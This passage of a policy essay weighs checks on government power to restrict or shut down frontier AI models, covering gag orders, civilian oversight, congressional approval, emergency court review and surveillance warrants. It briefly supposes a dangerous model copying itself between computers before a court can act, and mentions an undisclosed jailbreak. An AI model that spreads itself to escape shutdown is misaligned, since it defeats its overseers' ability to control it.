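A national security letter usually comes with a gag order forbidding the recipient to mention it. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received one in 2004 and sued as "John Doe". In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit drew on *Freedman*, a film censorship case, and required the FBI to go to court to justify a gag whenever a recipient objects. Congress wrote a similar rule into the USA FREEDOM Act, which also made the FBI review old gags.

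That is a real success, but it came slowly. Merrill could not publicly identify himself until 2010, and his gag was not fully lifted until 2015. Four Connecticut librarians won the right to speak in 2006, a few weeks after Congress finished debating the renewal of the Patriot Act. Their evidence would have been most useful during that debate. Very few other recipients ever sued.

The June directive on Fable 5 became a public controversy within hours because Anthropic was free to announce it. A shutdown law ought to protect that freedom. Officials may have good reason to keep a jailbreak's details secret until somebody fixes it, but knowing that an order exists would help an attacker very little.

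### Spreading the power around

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects governments to tighten control of frontier models whatever civil libertarians think, because the security risks are real and frightened officials will act on them. In *Locked Down*, he therefore looks for ways to divide that power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outsiders.

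In his essay, Leicht worries most about the National Security Agency, which has a central part under the June executive order in deciding which models raise national security concerns. He thinks that an agency that sees models before release will discover it can delay them without refusing any, by running its tests slowly or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday. Once the findings are classified, intelligence officials can also argue that nobody else knows enough to review the models. Leicht would keep civilian agencies involved and protect whistleblowers. He also likes the example of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and can compel evidence but does not regulate anyone.

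The events of 2026 only partly support preferring civilian agencies. The Commerce Department, which is civilian, withdrew two models without publishing a standard. Civilian control makes it easier for Congress and reporters to find out what happened, but it does not make officials careful. The record better supports using an accident investigator. Inspectors general have been most valuable when they had full access to information but no power to give orders, and an investigator set up the same way would give officials almost no new power to stretch.

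Leicht also wants outside evaluators to become better at testing models than the NSA, so that the government has no excuse for taking over the work. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in appeared within weeks, far sooner than any official review of the phone records programme. A president also cannot fire METR. But outside testers depend on someone else for access, and usually for money. Critics faulted Anthropic's draft bill for making testers rely on developers for both.

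In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should learn to regulate AI before they restrict it. In their view, nobody knows what the most powerful systems will do or when they will arrive, and hiring experts and building secure testing takes years. A government that starts only when the danger is obvious may regulate harshly and badly. Winter and Bullock would therefore avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparation. Given the stakes, they would accept even a 95 percent chance of wasting the money. The preparations they propose include reporting duties, whistleblower channels, government testing and definitions that officials can update quickly.

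Commerce's reliance on Amazon's tip in June is a good argument for building that expertise, but expertise doesn't prevent abuse. The NSA was extremely capable in 2006, and it used its skill to collect the whole country's call records.

Civil libertarians should pay most attention to the quickly updated definitions. An agency could reasonably adjust an outdated computing threshold, but letting it redefine what counts as an emergency would bring back the problem with the word "relevant". Congress can let the agency set the threshold while reserving for itself the power to define an emergency.

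Cato asks for limits on the sanctions as well as on the safety rules. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) argues that policymakers have hurried to restrain AI companies while the government's power to punish those companies has few clear limits, which puts protected expression at risk. On this view, limits on government are just as urgent. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic supports the point, since the D.C. Circuit upheld it under wording that requires no hostile intent. A narrow trigger and a duty to publish reasons should therefore also apply to procurement and export orders against AI developers.

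Published reasons would also let outsiders check whether officials treat similar cases the same way. The Cato Institute pointed out in June that doing so implied sending letters to other labs too.

### Asking Congress first

Under LawAI's "advice and consent" proposal, Congress would ban the government by default from using AI in certain areas, perhaps criminal investigation, domestic intelligence, prosecution and military deployment at home. To use a system in one of these areas, the president would have to send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results and the people allowed to operate it. Congress would then vote on that system alone. Narrow AI tools and testing would be approved in advance. Employees who knowingly broke the ban could face prosecution, as could companies that helped them.

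The concern is that AI might replace soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an illegal order and have reason to, because they can go to prison for obeying it. The threat of prison would not deter an AI system built to obey, and one system might do the work of a whole department. LawAI imagines a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and tax or mortgage records, finds thousands of unnoticed crimes and recommends whom to prosecute. Officials could use it against their opponents without breaking any existing rule about collecting data.

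One objection to LawAI's scheme is that it relies on Congress, which can barely pass a budget. LawAI accepts that gridlock could deprive the government of useful tools, and would give Congress its own technical office to help it judge proposals. But while the force authorisation remains in effect because Congress will not vote to end it, under LawAI's scheme the president would not have the power unless Congress acted.

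A frightened Congress can still approve too much, as it did in 2001, when it authorised a war three days after the September 11 attacks. If Congress had to vote on a particular system with named users, it might grant a narrower permission, though a determined president could also ask it to repeal the whole scheme.

### What a check costs when the danger is real

Each of these checks can slow the response to a real emergency. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes a warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that losing Section 702 would increase the risk to American forces. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Without it, the agencies would generally need an individual court order after March 2027, with evidence that the target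 is a foreign power or its agent. In 2025 they had 349,823 targets, while the surveillance court received 257 proposed applications, so moving every target to individual orders would multiply the court's work more than a thousandfold. In practice the agencies would drop most of the targets, including some that matter.

AI shutdown orders would be far rarer, perhaps a handful a year, so a court could hear each of them. The greater difficulty is time, because a model that is copying itself between computers could do its damage before a judge begins to review the order.

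Under foreign intelligence law, the attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance at once but must apply to the court within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance ends and the government generally cannot use what it gathered. A similar rule for AI would let an official stop a dangerous model immediately but require the government to defend the order in court within days, with the developer present. The order should end automatically if the government misses the deadline.

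In less extreme cases, the government usually has time to do more before it acts. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official saying that export controls came only after "begging them for hours to work with us". If that disputed account is right, the government also had hours to describe the threat in writing.

Expiry dates and court hearings at which both sides appear have the best record. Expiry dates do not hinder the response to an emergency, and they gave Congress repeated chances to correct a law, though it often wasted them. Hearings with both sides present defeated the legal justification for the phone records programme and changed the rules on gag orders. Investigators with full access have the next best record, provided that they can publish their findings and the president cannot easily remove them. A secret court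 that heard only from the government was the worst at catching what the government left out. Such a court should never be the only check on an AI order, even where the evidence is classified.

Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, argues for sunset clauses in AI policy generally, observing that "Laws, like zombies, are hard to kill." His model bill would block state regulation of AI development for three years, after which the block would expire unless Congress extended it. The argument for sunset clauses is stronger for a power to switch models off, because the people affected would find it harder to escape a mistake.

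### Limits on what the government may buy and search

Some civil libertarians think the attention to AI companies is misplaced. To limit surveillance, they would rather restrict the government's access to personal data than weaken rules on testing models. A warrant requirement would make Americans' messages in intelligence databases much harder to search, while repealing California's safety law would not remove any of those messages. The ban on data purchases that Guariglia wants would keep agencies from obtaining other records.

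People who disagree about AI regulation agree on many of these safeguards. The Cato Institute (2026) argued in April that AI makes it more important to close the "data broker loophole". Demand Progress (2026), in *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, asks for the same thing and a warrant rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for binding rules on AI developers, supports the Government Surveillance Reform Act because it would require warrants for searches of Americans' communications, with exceptions for emergencies. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, would go further and extend the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal records about individuals, with independent oversight.

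In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal district court held that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about an American. It was the first court to reach that conclusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, and the case is on appeal.

Requiring warrants would have a drawback here too. In 2025, four agencies used more than 15,000 search terms linked to Americans, far more than the surveillance court could handle at its present size. Some searches would fall under the emergency exceptions, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that a serious suspicion would usually meet the standard for a warrant. The oversight board's 2023 finding suggests that the government would lose relatively little by giving up the remaining searches. Agencies could still search foreigners'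 messages without a warrant.

On surveillance, the argument for starting with the government's data is very strong, but it does not address the other complaints about safety mandates. A complete ban on buying location data would not have kept Fable 5 on sale in June, and a warrant rule would not help an official decide when a model is too dangerous to release. Someone worried about licensing or censorship still has to read the AI bills closely. But relaxing the state safety laws in exchange for privacy would be a poor trade, because hardly any personal data is collected under them.
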